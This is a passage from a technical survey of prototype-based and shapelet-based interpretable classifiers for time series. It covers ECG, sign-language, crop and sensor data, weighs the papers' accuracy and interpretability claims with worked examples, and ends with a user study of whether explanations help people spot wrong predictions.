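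They then turned every segment into a picture of its curve, because clinicians also judge these recordings by eye. The decoder therefore produces pictures, not lists of voltages. One drawback is that drawing a thin spike slightly too late can produce about twice the squared error of leaving it out, because the decoder misses the pixels of the real spike and also fills in pixels that should be blank. This matters here because the classes differ in the timing of their spikes.

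Gee and colleagues found that when classes overlap, the original network's prototypes tend to become extreme cases, which are little help with the babies near a class boundary. They added a penalty to spread the prototypes out:

$$\text{PDL}=\frac{1}{\log D+\varepsilon},\qquad D=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i>j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2.$$

$D$ is roughly the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest neighbour. Raising it from 2 to 10 lowers the penalty from 1.44 to 0.43, but raising it further to 100 lowers it only to 0.22, so moving prototypes that are already far apart even farther reduces the penalty little. The formula works this way only while $D$ is above 1. At 0.5, the logarithm is negative and the penalty is −1.44, lower than for any well-spread set of prototypes. This may not matter in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, where distances tend to be large.

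With ten prototypes, the penalty raised accuracy on the heart recordings from 92.1% to 93.1%. That is the result for the best of three penalty strengths, so the true gain may be smaller. On breathing recordings, the best setting reached 82.3%, compared with 81.4% without the penalty, but repeated runs varied by almost four points, so this difference is weak evidence that the penalty helped.

In the class with the slowest heartbeats, one decoded prototype is a curve in which the gaps between beats keep getting longer, and another shows a single sudden pause. Nobody had labelled these patterns separately. With few prototypes, the decoder drew near-perfect curves, but adding more prototypes to improve accuracy made the curves noisy.

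As with handwritten digits, the accuracy of the picture depends on the decoder. *P2ExNet* (2020), which uses prototypes for short patches of a series, checks this by plotting decoded prototypes next to the nearest real patches. The differences are small in the two examples shown.

### Showing a real sequence

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) dropped the decoder because its output might not be a meaningful sequence. The paper's network, ProSeNet, handles any ordered data, including text. Its encoder is usually an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The summary after the last step is the latent vector for the whole sequence.

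If $d_i$ is the distance from this vector to prototype $i$, the similarity is

$$a_i=\exp(-d_i^2).$$

The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the distance grows, so a user can judge it without knowing anything else about the network. ProtoPNet's scores have no such fixed scale. The time-series network's weights from prototypes to classes can't be negative, so every prototype either raises a class's score or has no effect on it.

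Ming and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that reads "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". Two prototypes account for most of the prediction:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good food but worst service" | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| "service is really slow" | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The contributions add up to 1.78. If nothing supported the "positive" class, softmax would turn this into a probability of about 86% for "negative". The similarities may surprise a reader, because the review and the second prototype both complain of slow service, but the review's similarity to the first prototype is much higher. Like the review, the first prototype praises the food before complaining. The higher similarity makes sense for the sentence as a whole, but the user has to work out why, because the LSTM's distance does not come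 with a reason.

Every few training cycles, ProSeNet projects each prototype onto the nearest training sequence, which it can also shorten. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsequences, too many to try for every sentence in the data, so the algorithm removes one word at a time and keeps the three best candidates at each step. It then sets the prototype to the shortened sequence's encoding, so the vector still matches the displayed words exactly. Shortening cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words for reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids for proteins, without a significant change in accuracy.

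Ming and colleagues left the heartbeat sequences whole. They trained ProSeNet on 87,000 single beats in five groups and kept 23 prototypes. Its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.0% for a similar network without prototypes, though its average precision across the groups was five points lower. They plot each prototype as a bold curve, with the closest test heartbeats as faint lines behind it. One prototype has a long flat stretch where a beat is missing. The faint lines are useful because they show how much a beat can vary and still match the prototype.

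But the encoder compresses a whole heartbeat into one vector, so the plot cannot show which part of the curve made it similar to the prototype. Two beats might be close in latent space because of the flat stretch, the height of the spike, or both.

### ProtoTSNet

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, keep the time axis in latent space, so a prototype can be part of a series. They designed the network for series with several channels, such as the readings of several sensors. If a series has $d$ channels and $T$ time steps, the network classifies it as follows:

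1. It makes several copies of the series, typically 32. In each copy, a mask keeps a random selection of $\lfloor rd\rfloor$ channels and sets the rest to zero. With ten channels and $r=0.5$, every copy keeps five.
2. A separate small encoder reads each copy and outputs one number per time step. This arrangement is called a *grouped convolution*, and it prevents the copies from exchanging information.
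3. A mixing layer replaces the 32 numbers at each time step with 32 weighted sums of them. It does not combine different time steps.
4. Each prototype is a block of latent numbers covering $L$ steps. The network slides it along the series, measures the squared distance at every position, converts the distances with ProtoPNet's logarithm and keeps the highest similarity.
5. The class scores are weighted sums of these similarities.

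ProtoTSNet uses masks because the channels in a time series may have little to do with one another. The red, green and blue values of a photograph all describe the same object, but one of ten sensors might record only noise. An ordinary encoder would mix that noise into every latent number. In ProtoTSNet, some of the small encoders never receive the noise, and the mixing layer can give low weights to those that do.

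### Which channels matter?

The mixing layer also provides a score for how important each channel is. Let $\delta_{im}$ be 1 if small encoder $i$ receives channel $m$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from that encoder to latent number $j$. The importance of channel $m$ is

$$I_m=\sum_{j}\Big|\sum_{i}\delta_{im}\,w_{ij}\Big|.$$

Suppose there are three channels, two small encoders and two latent numbers. The first encoder receives channels A and B, with weights 2 and −1. The second receives B and C, with weights 0.5 and 1. The importance of A is 2 + 1 = 3, that of B is |2 + 0.5| + |−1 + 1| = 2.5, and that of C is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

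In this example, channel B scores lower than A even though it reaches the latent numbers by every route that A does and by two more. Its score is lower because the weights −1 and 1 cancel in the formula, but those weights multiply the outputs of different encoders, which need not cancel in the network itself. The formula also ignores what happens inside each encoder, so a channel gets full credit even if the encoder that receives it doesn't use it. Małkus and colleagues warn that high values of $r$ lead to overestimates, since more channels then share each encoder. The scores also apply to the network as a whole, so they cannot show that one prototype depends on the first channel and another on the second.

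In a simple test, Małkus and colleagues generated series with three channels and four classes. Only two of the channels, and only the first 40 of 100 time steps, carried information about the class. The network classified every test series correctly and, as intended, gave the uninformative channel low importance. All four prototypes overlapped the informative part, but one also covered a good deal of random signal. Part of a pattern was enough to identify the class, so nothing in training pushed that prototype to move further. With real data, a user would not know which part of the plotted curve to ignore.

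### How ProtoTSNet learns

Małkus and colleagues first train the encoder for 50 epochs (passes through the data) as half of an autoencoder. The decoder serves only to make the encoder keep enough detail to reconstruct the series, and they discard it afterwards. They then add random prototypes and train these and the mixing layer for another 50 epochs with the encoder frozen.

The main training repeats ProtoPNet's three stages four times. The first stage trains the mixing layer together with the encoder and prototypes. The loss uses ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs, plus a penalty that pushes the mixing layer's weights towards zero.

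This design depends heavily on pretraining. Małkus and colleagues compared four versions of the network on 30 data sets and ranked them on each. The full version had an average rank of 1.90, but the same masked encoder without pretraining had the worst average rank, 3.03. An ordinary encoder without pretraining averaged 2.33, and its gap to the full version was not statistically significant. The masks make the importance scores possible, but the experiment doesn't establish that they improve accuracy.

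In the main comparison of eight methods on the same 30 data sets, ProtoTSNet had an average rank of 3.90. ROCKET, which uses random convolutional filters and offers no explanations, had the best average rank, 2.73, even though Małkus and colleagues ranked it last on the four data sets where it exceeded the computing limits.

They conclude that ProtoTSNet is the best of the methods with built-in explanations. Its closest rival, with an average rank of 4.43, uses shapelets, short stretches of signal whose presence helps to identify a class. But the shapelet method failed to finish on five data sets and was ranked last on each of them. On the 25 that both methods finished, the shapelet method was more accurate on 13, ProtoTSNet was more accurate on 11, and they tied on one. ProtoTSNet's lead thus depends on its need for less computing power, which is a real advantage but is separate from accuracy.

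### From two curves to a path

The clearest pictures come from Libras, a data set named after Brazilian Sign Language. According to OpenML, four people performed hand movements over two sessions, in videos of about seven seconds each. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Libras Movement* page lists 15 types of movement with 24 examples each. The data set's creators took 45 evenly spaced frames from each video and recorded the centre of the hand in each frame. Each example is therefore a series with two channels, the hand's horizontal and vertical positions.

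One can plot the two channels against time, as with a heartbeat, or plot one against the other. Here is an invented movement of five frames:

| Frame | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The hand's horizontal position plotted against time is a straight rising line, and its vertical position is a hump. Most people would need a moment to combine the two. Plotting the same ten numbers as vertical against horizontal position shows the hand's path, an arch from left to right.

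Małkus and colleagues draw each of ProtoTSNet's prototypes by plotting the full path of the hand in the training example and colouring the prototype's segment blue. One prototype is a single arch, and another is a short zigzag in which the hand reverses direction. Next to each, they show the four test recordings that match it best, with the matching segments in blue, and these look alike. But they chose the two prototypes for their high weights, so these are likely to be among the network's better examples.

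These pictures use two prototypes per class instead of ten. In some classes, the two cover different movements or different parts of one recording. In others, they cover nearly the same part of the same recording, which is called prototype collapse. A user would not notice this by comparing the two latent vectors, but can easily see it when the pictures show two identical blue arches.

### What the path leaves out

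The plotted path shows the training signal, but the network compares latent numbers. In the main experiment, a Libras prototype covers half of a recording, or about 22 frames. The plotted segment has 44 coordinates, while the prototype has 32 × 22 = 704 latent numbers. Because there are only two channels, the mask formula gives each small encoder only one, so it receives either horizontal or vertical movement. The plot doesn't show what the encoders extract from these positions or how the mixing layer combines the results. Two arches that look the same could therefore be far apart in latent space, and an arch could be close to a zigzag.

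Małkus and colleagues measured how often the prototype with the highest activation belonged to the correct class. The median over the 15 classes was about 90%, but the figure was 40% for class 7 and 8% for class 2. A prototype picked at random would belong to the correct class about 7% of the time.

The network may still classify many class 2 recordings correctly, because the class score adds up all the weighted activations, and some prototypes have positive weights for classes other than their own. But a user who looks up the best match for a class 2 recording will nearly always see a segment from a different type of movement. The path may be clear and even resemble the recording, but it is evidence for the wrong class, or for the right one only through a weight that the picture does not show.

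Negative weights, which make a match with one class count against another, cause a similar difficulty. Małkus and colleagues removed nearly all of them by strengthening the penalty on the last layer, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.2%, or five or six more mistakes on average across 180 test recordings. A moderate penalty, which left a few negative weights, had already lowered accuracy to 85.6%. Explanations can therefore rely almost entirely on resemblances here, with a modest loss of accuracy. For comparison, the network with ten prototypes per class reached 90.1%.

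The drawing also omits speed, because a path shows only where the hand went. If one person starts an arch slowly and finishes it quickly, and another does the reverse, they produce the same path from different time series, which the network may treat differently. Dots at equal time intervals along the path would show the timing, as do the plots against time that Małkus and colleagues also provide.

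The ends of the blue segment are approximate, because each latent number has a receptive field that extends a few time steps to either side. If a small encoder had three layers with filters five steps wide, its receptive field would be 13 steps, and a segment of 22 steps would depend on up to 34 of the 45 frames. Plotting only the 22 steps would leave out some that affected the score, but plotting all 34 would include some that hardly affected it.

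A prototype can be drawn as a trajectory for only a few of the 30 data sets. Only three have just two channels, and one of those contains heart recordings, where plotting one channel against the other would not show a movement that most people could recognise. Two other data sets have 963 and 1,345 channels. For 10 of the 30, the prototype length that worked best in cross-validation was the entire series, so the prototype does not pick out any particular part of the signal.

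### Prototypes for a 12-lead heart recording

Hospital heart recordings show how far the idea extends beyond simple paths. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) has 12 channels, called leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, used 21,799 ten-second ECGs with 71 possible labels, several of which can apply to one patient. Two doctors sorted the labels by the kind of evidence that a reader looks for, and each group got its own branch of the network:

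| Branch | Labels | What a prototype covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The full ten seconds | Atrial flutter |
| Morphology (the shape of the waves) | 52 | About 0.94 seconds in all leads | A heart attack affecting the front of the heart |
| Global | 3 | The full ten seconds in all leads | Electrolyte disturbance |

Matching a prototype's length to the abnormality makes sensible use of what doctors already know. An irregular rhythm is visible only over many beats, so a one-second prototype could not represent it. A ten-second prototype for a misshapen wave would contain mostly irrelevant signal.

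The morphology branch works most like ProtoPNet. Its encoder reduces 1,000 time points to 32 latent steps, and each prototype covers three of them. In one example, the network matches seconds 5.0 to 5.9 of a patient's ECG with seconds 8.9 to 9.8 of a training ECG, with a similarity of 9.09. The plot shows both stretches in all 12 leads. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the match comes from a raised part of the curve in the leads nearest the front of the heart, which they had to infer from the plot, as a user would.

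ProtoECGNet averages the five highest similarities along the recording, so the highlighted second accounts for only part of the score. The other four windows have the same weight in the average, though their similarities are somewhat lower. They may overlap with the highlighted window or contain similar beats elsewhere.

The encoder's receptive field is a bigger problem. Sethi and colleagues based this encoder on a ResNet-18. With that network's standard layers, one latent step can depend on 435 time points, and three neighbouring steps can depend on 499, or about five seconds. The plot highlights less than one second. The effective area is probably much smaller than the full receptive field, as it is in photographs, but the highlighted curve may not contain what produced the match.

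Training adds another reason for caution. Some heart conditions often occur together, and ordinary separation costs would push their prototypes apart. Sethi and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares every pair of prototypes:

$$\frac{\bar S_{\text{apart}}-\bar S_{\text{together}}}{\sqrt P}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of prototypes, and both $\bar S$ terms are weighted averages of the similarity between pairs of prototypes. In $\bar S_{\text{together}}$, a pair's weight is $C_{ij}$, which measures how often the two prototypes' labels occur together. In $\bar S_{\text{apart}}$, the weight is $1-C_{ij}$. If 100 patients have at least one of two conditions and 40 have both, $C_{ij}$ is 0.4. The loss is low when prototypes are similar for conditions that often occur together and dissimilar for conditions that rarely do.

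The new loss clearly improves the predictions, raising the main measure, AUROC, from 0.886 to 0.913. AUROC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random ECG with a given label than to one without it, averaged over the labels. But the loss also pulls together the prototypes of conditions that often occur together but look different on an ECG. Closeness in latent space then becomes a poorer guide to what looks alike on the plot.

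The best network without prototypes reached 0.925, so building in the explanations lowered the score by about 0.012. When Sethi and colleagues weighted the labels by how common they are, the difference shrank to 0.0015, well within the margin of error. Dividing the network into three branches added little accuracy, since a single branch with one-second prototypes for all 71 labels already reached 0.909.

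### Prototypes that match no recording

All of ProtoECGNet's prototypes come from real ECGs. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assigns them to diagnoses later, but it also finishes by projecting them onto real recordings. The paper distinguishes these prototypes from latent centroids, which are average vectors that help organise the latent space but are not meant to explain anything to a user.

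The prototypes of PDFTime, a network that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, designed for time series of all kinds, are centroids of this sort. Gradient descent does not change them. After each batch of training data, prototype $p$ moves slightly towards a weighted average $\tilde p$ of the latent vectors of its class:

$$p\leftarrow\gamma\,p+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde p.$$

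With $\gamma=0.99$, the prototype covers 1% of the distance at each step. The vectors most similar to the prototype get the most weight, so different prototypes can settle in different parts of a class. The network then classifies a new series by its cosine similarity to each class's prototypes.

PDFTime averages 78.3% accuracy on ten multichannel data sets, compared with 75.4% for a version with an ordinary last layer, so the prototypes help here. ProtoTSNet averages 67.2% on the same data sets. The two networks differ in many other ways, and nearly half of the gap between them comes from a single data set of handwriting movements, but nothing in the comparison suggests that accuracy requires prototypes a user can look up.

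Song, Zhang and colleagues plot their prototypes beside the original series and write that the model offers a "direct and lossless link" between its latent reasoning and physical signals. Their description of the method does not support this, because it includes neither a projection step nor a decoder, and an average of latent vectors need not be the encoding of any real series. The encoder is also a transformer, so even a single latent vector can depend on the whole series and does not correspond to a definite stretch of the signal.

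Their list of limitations at the end of the paper is more accurate. They write that prototype similarity makes the step from features to decision easier to interpret, while the extraction of features from the signal "remains implicit". The same is true of ProSeNet, ProtoTSNet and ProtoECGNet, even though each can plot a real recording for every prototype.

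## Can the comparison be made on the raw signal?

A stricter design skips feature extraction. The prototype is a piece of signal, and the classifier measures its distance from the input by comparing the two one reading at a time, so a plot of both shows exactly the numbers used in that calculation. This direct comparison works poorly for photographs but is more practical for time series, which are much smaller.

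### Shapelets

*Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) introduced shapelets, short stretches of signal that help to identify a class, using the example of stinging nettles and false nettles, two plants that people often confuse. Ye and Keogh converted the outline of each leaf into a series of numbers. Comparing whole outlines did little better than guessing, because insect bites and different stem lengths outweighed the small difference between the species. One short stretch did separate them, because the stem of a stinging nettle meets the leaf at almost 90 degrees and that of a false nettle at a much shallower angle. The resulting classifier labels a leaf a false nettle if any stretch of its outline lies within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet, and a stinging nettle otherwise.

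To find the best match, the algorithm slides the shapelet along the series and keeps the smallest distance. For a shapelet $s$ with $L$ readings and a series $x$ with $Q$, Lipiński, in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, gives the distance as

$$M=\min_{1\le j\le Q-L+1}\ \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}(x_{j+l-1}-s_l)^2.$$

Suppose the series is (1, 1, 2, 5, 3, 1, 1, 2) and the shapelet is a small peak, (2, 5, 2).

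| Start | Stretch of the series | Squared differences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 16, 0 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 9, 9 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 1 | 9, 4, 1 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 16, 1 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 16, 0 | 5.67 |

The user can see that the distance of 0.33 comes from the third reading, which is 3 in the best match and 2 in the shapelet. A latent distance is also a sum of squared differences, but nobody knows what each difference refers to.

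Ye and Keogh choose the shapelet by trying every stretch of every training series. For each candidate, they measure its distance to all the training series and look for the threshold that best separates the two classes. They score each threshold by its *information gain*, which is how much it reduces entropy (a measure of how mixed a group is). A group with four leaves of each species has an entropy of 1 bit. If a threshold puts three stinging nettles on one side and the other five leaves on the other, the average entropy falls to 0.45 bits, so the gain is 0.55 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect split.

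A data set of 200 series with 275 readings each has 7,480,200 candidate shapelets, and Ye and Keogh estimate that checking them all would take about three days. They found shortcuts that skip more than 99.9% of the calculations. Every shapelet found by this search is part of a real training series, so it doesn't need projection.

### How raw distance goes wrong

Measuring distance on the signal does not guarantee that close curves look alike. Suppose sensor drift raises every reading in the toy series by 2. The curve keeps its shape, but the peak is now (4, 7, 5), at a distance of 5.67 from the peak-shaped shapelet. The nearly flat stretch (3, 3, 4) is at a distance of only 3, so it becomes the best match.

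This mismatch is easy to diagnose from the plot, unlike one in latent space. It is also easy to correct by subtracting from the shapelet and each stretch its own average before comparing them. The peak's distance then drops to 0.22, while the flat stretch's distance is 2.89. But this correction discards the signal's level, which would be a mistake if the classes differ in level.

Stretching causes a similar problem. If the peak rises and falls more slowly, as in (1, 2, 3.5, 5, 3.5, 2, 1, 1), the smallest distance is 1.5 instead of 0.33. The usual remedy is *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and squeezes the time axis to find the best alignment between two curves. However, this can remove useful information about timing. In *Pixel-wise Agricultural Image Time Series Classification*, Vincent, Ponce and Aubry (2023) identified crops in Austria by finding the most similar training series.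 Their accuracy, averaged over the crops, was 35.0% with ordinary distance and 23.0% with dynamic time warping, probably because crops grow at different times of the year.

Keeping only the smallest distance also discards the order of events. In *INSHAPE*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) generated series with one upward and one downward peak, where the class depended only on which came first. Four shapelet methods, with the shapelet length set to the true length of a peak, reached accuracies of 52.2% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing. A shapelet long enough to cover both peaks solves the task, but it also covers the irrelevant signal between them. One of the four methods, ShapeNet, compares latent vectors, so the use of raw distance did not cause this failure. ProtoPNet has the same limitation because it keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype.

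### Learned shapelets

Searching limits the shapelets to stretches that occur in the training data. Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning time-series shapelets*, instead treat the readings of a shapelet as parameters and adjust them by gradient descent, together with the classifier. For two classes, the score is a weighted sum of distances,

$$\hat y=w_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\hat M_k,\qquad \hat M_k=\frac{\sum_j D_{k,j}\,e^{\alpha D_{k,j}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha D_{k,j}}},$$

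where $D_{k,j}$ is the distance to shapelet $k$ at position $j$. The second formula is a smooth version of the minimum. With a negative $\alpha$, the smallest distances get the most weight. For the six distances in the table, it gives 0.47 when $\alpha$ is −1 and 0.33, the true minimum, when $\alpha$ is −5. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (2020) considers the smoothing unnecessary, because gradient descent can work with the ordinary minimum.

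Learning shapelets avoids the long search, and on 28 data sets the method did significantly better overall than 13 others. But the learned shapelets may no longer resemble any real signal. Lipiński's derivation of the gradient shows that each training step moves a shapelet towards the matching stretch of signal if a smaller distance would improve the prediction, and away from it if a larger one would. The loss contains only the classification error and a penalty on large weights, so it doesn't reward shapelets for resembling real signals.

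*Generalised Interpretable Shapelets* notes that the distance between a shapelet and a series can be good for prediction even if the two are not similar. For example, the flat shapelet (20, 20, 20) looks nothing like the toy series, and its distance to the series is 279. If the peak reached 10 instead of 5, the distance would be 238. A threshold of 260 would therefore perfectly separate series with the low peak from series with the high peak, even though the shapelet resembles neither.

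ProtoPNet limits this kind of drift with its cluster cost and uses projection to remove the rest. ShapeConv, a later shapelet method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, adds a penalty to keep its shapelets close to meaningful stretches of signal. Even without such a penalty, users can at least see when a learned shapelet has drifted, since a flat line at 20 is obviously not part of the data.

### Prototypes that can bend

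Vincent and colleagues deal with shifts and stretching by letting the prototype change slightly before the comparison. Their data are satellite images of farmland. Each pixel gives a series that records its brightness in several colour and infrared bands over 8 to 14 months. Every crop has one prototype, a set of curves covering the whole period, and the method can alter it in two ways:

- **Time warp:** evenly spaced dates on the prototype can each move by up to seven days, and the curve between them stretches or shrinks smoothly.
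- **Offset:** each band can move up or down by a fixed amount.

If $P_k$ is the prototype of crop $k$, $h$ the time warp and $b$ the offset, the altered prototype is

$$R_k(t)=P_k\big(h(t)\big)+b.$$

The method adjusts every crop's prototype to the input in this way and predicts the crop whose adjusted prototype has the smallest squared error. An offset would solve the sensor problem above by raising the shapelet to the level of the drifted peak.

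A neural network predicts the warp and offset for each prototype. Nobody can read how it computes them, but the user can plot the altered prototype over the input and recalculate the error. The plot doesn't show whether a better warp existed for the correct crop. If the network predicted a poor one, the model might have chosen the wrong crop as a result.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the crops. The German test data come from the year after the training data, while the other test sets cover the same period as their training data. TapNet is a useful comparison because it learns its class prototypes in latent space. OS-CNN is a convolutional network without prototypes.

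| Method | France (%) | Austria (%) | South Africa (%) | Germany, next year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average curve of each crop | 48.4 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 55.5 |
| With time warp | 51.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| With time warp and offset | 53.8 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| With both and a contrastive loss | 59.1 | 70.5 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| TapNet | 60.3 | 77.3 | 56.7 | 43.7 |
| OS-CNN | 68.1 | 81.2 | 60.3 | 39.2 |

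The contrastive loss trains the correct prototype to fit better than the others, whereas the versions without it only learn to reproduce their own crop. With this loss, the raw prototypes score 1.2 to 6.8 points below TapNet on the first three data sets, and further below OS-CNN.

In Germany the order reverses, and the prototypes without the contrastive loss beat TapNet by 19.2 points. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to year-to-year changes in the weather, which hurt more complex models. The margin somewhat overstates the prototypes' advantage, because anyone choosing between the two versions on validation data from the training year would have picked the contrastive one, which scored 75.5% against 64.9%. On the following year it scores 54.2%, 10.5 points above TapNet but slightly below the plain average curves.

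The contrastive loss also made the prototypes fit the test series less closely on three of the four data sets. As with learned shapelets, though to a lesser degree, training for accuracy pulled the prototypes away from the signal they are supposed to represent.

How much a prototype can change shape has to be chosen carefully. Winter wheat and rye have similar curves, so a flexible enough prototype of one can fit the other. Vincent and colleagues list this as one cause of their model's errors and suggest basing the allowed changes on actual weather.

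### Choosing the stretches separately for each series

Most shapelet methods use one set of shapelets for the whole data set. Lee and colleagues argue that such shapelets often fit an individual series badly, so the explanation shows curves that do not line up with the input. INSHAPE takes its shapelets from the input itself:

1. An algorithm called PELT cuts the series wherever its statistical behaviour changes.
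2. A selector network decides which segments to keep.
3. The method sets all other readings to zero and leaves the kept segments in their places.
4. A deep network, InceptionTime, classifies the result.

The two networks train together to minimize the classification error plus a penalty for every reading kept. On 128 single-channel data sets from the UCR archive, a standard collection, INSHAPE keeps an average of 2.4 segments per series. These segments cover 49% of the series, so the highlighted part is often large.

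INSHAPE does not compare these segments with a prototype. The user can see which parts of the signal InceptionTime received, but not what it detected in them. The discarded segments can still slightly affect the prediction. The selector rejects segments because of their shape and InceptionTime receives zeros in their place, so the positions of the zeros carry some information about what was there.

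Lee and colleagues summarise a whole data set by collecting the kept segments of each class, grouping them with a fast version of dynamic time warping, and using the centre of each group as a population-level shapelet. In a set of heartbeat recordings, two classes share a shapelet near the start of the beat but tend to have different ones later.

They tested the summary by replacing every kept segment with the nearest population-level shapelet and classifying the series again. Accuracy on 18 data sets was 81.45%, compared with 78.76% for the best of the other shapelet methods. In another experiment on 18 UCR data sets, apparently the same ones, INSHAPE reached 86.77% with the original segments. The summary thus preserves most of what the network uses, but losing the detail of individual segments lowers accuracy by about five points.

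### Does matching in latent space give better accuracy?

Lee and colleagues ran several methods on the UCR archive and on the 30 multichannel data sets of the UEA archive. The Shapelet Bottleneck Model (SBM), a 2025 method, classifies by distances to learned shapelets.

| Method | What it compares | Single-channel accuracy (%) | Multichannel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (2014) | Raw signal | 62.62 | 71.50 |
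| ShapeConv | Raw signal | 74.79 | 66.55 |
| SBM | Raw signal | 73.75 | 72.77 |
| ShapeNet | Latent vectors | 72.13 | 63.06 |
| INSHAPE | No prototypes; a deep network reads selected segments | 84.05 | 74.29 |

ShapeNet is less accurate than SBM on both archives, so moving the comparison into latent space does not by itself improve accuracy. ProtoTSNet, from 2025, was about as accurate as a shapelet classifier on the data sets that both could finish. The shapelet classifier was not fully transparent either, because Małkus and colleagues fed its distances into a rotation forest, a large collection of decision trees. A user could check each distance but would struggle to follow the decision.

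Deep networks do better when nothing restricts how they process the signal. SBM's single-channel accuracy rises from 73.75% to 79.88% when a deep network that reads the whole series is added to it. INSHAPE leads SBM by 10.3 points on single-channel data but by only 1.5 points on multichannel data, where it does worse than SBM on 14 of the 30 data sets.

As in ProtoPNet, a few raw comparisons are also rarely enough to determine the prediction. With only its three most important shapelets, SBM's single-channel accuracy falls from 73.75% to 42.17%. All its shapelets together, each placed where it best matches a series, cover 98% of that series. Each comparison is easy to read, but there are too many to pick out what mattered.

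### DPSN

In *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples*, Tang, Liu and Long (2020) present DPSN, a network that combines a latent prototype with a shapelet and learns from a handful of examples per class. It slides a window along each series and uses a Fourier transform to split each stretch into slow and fast waves. It drops the fast waves, codes the slow ones as short "words", and counts how often each word occurs. A small network turns the counts into a latent vector. Each class's prototype is the average of its vectors, as in other few-shot networks.

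This prototype cannot be turned back into a curve, because the coding replaces exact values with letters and the counts do not record where in the series each word occurred. DPSN therefore displays the real training series whose latent vector is closest to the average.

It then searches that series for a shapelet. It removes the fast waves from each stretch, measures its sliding distance to every training series, and keeps the stretch whose distances best separate the class from the other classes. For pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown, the shapelets fell around midnight, when the streets are busy at weekends and almost empty on weekdays.

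Smoothing the shapelet is sensible because it hides detail that the word counts could not have captured. But Tang and colleagues overstate the shapelet's role when they call it "what the model uses to achieve classification". DPSN classifies by distance to the average in latent space and finds the shapelet only after training. The shapelet shows a real difference between the classes, but that difference may not have determined the prediction.

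With six training examples per class, DPSN was more accurate than a classifier based on shapelet distances on 16 of 18 small data sets. It did badly on the BME data set, with 72.0% accuracy, while an older method using the same word counts reached 82.7%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to separate groups within BME's classes, which a single average cannot represent.

### Replacing the curve with a sketch

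Raw comparison becomes less useful as the number of channels grows. An ordinary distance measure gives every channel the same weight, so several noisy sensors can outweigh the one that matters. The plot also gets harder to read. A wearable device may record nine channels of acceleration and rotation, and few people could tell from a plot of all nine whether the wearer was walking on flat ground or climbing stairs.

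One way around this is to have the user sketch a picture for each class before training, such as a figure on a staircase. An encoder converts each series into a latent vector, and a second network learns to turn that vector into the sketch for its class. After training, the second network also draws the prototypes. If a prototype lies between two classes, its drawing blends their sketches, which shows the user that the network has difficulty telling them apart.

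These pictures are easy to recognise, but they contain nothing from the signal. If one prototype responded to the rhythm of the steps and another to the tilt of the body, both could produce the same sketch of a figure on a staircase. The sketch works much like a class label, and the comparison still takes place in latent space.

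## Do these explanations help people judge and correct a network?

Users of a prototype network have to decide whether to believe a prediction and, if something looks wrong, what to change. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied the first decision in 19 experiments, each with 50 online workers. The experiments covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps: GradCAM, which is post hoc, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

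### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In one task, workers saw a bird photograph with the explanation for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. They did not see species names, so they could not rely on their knowledge of birds. For ProtoPNet, they saw the matched regions but not the technical details, which Kim and colleagues left out after pilot studies.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) |
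|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |

The experiment had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it doesn't quite support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions". Workers may simply have assumed that the computer was usually right. ProtoPNet's 53.6% is also indistinguishable from chance, given how much the workers varied. The table does show that the explanations were poor at exposing errors. ProtoPNet's were among the better ones, with a gap of about 20 points between right and wrong predictions, while ProtoTree's gap was only 3.

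In a second task, workers saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would score 25%. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, workers were right 71.2% of the time with GradCAM's post hoc heat maps. With built-in explanations, they were right 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, success with GradCAM fell to 26.4%. This task did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs.

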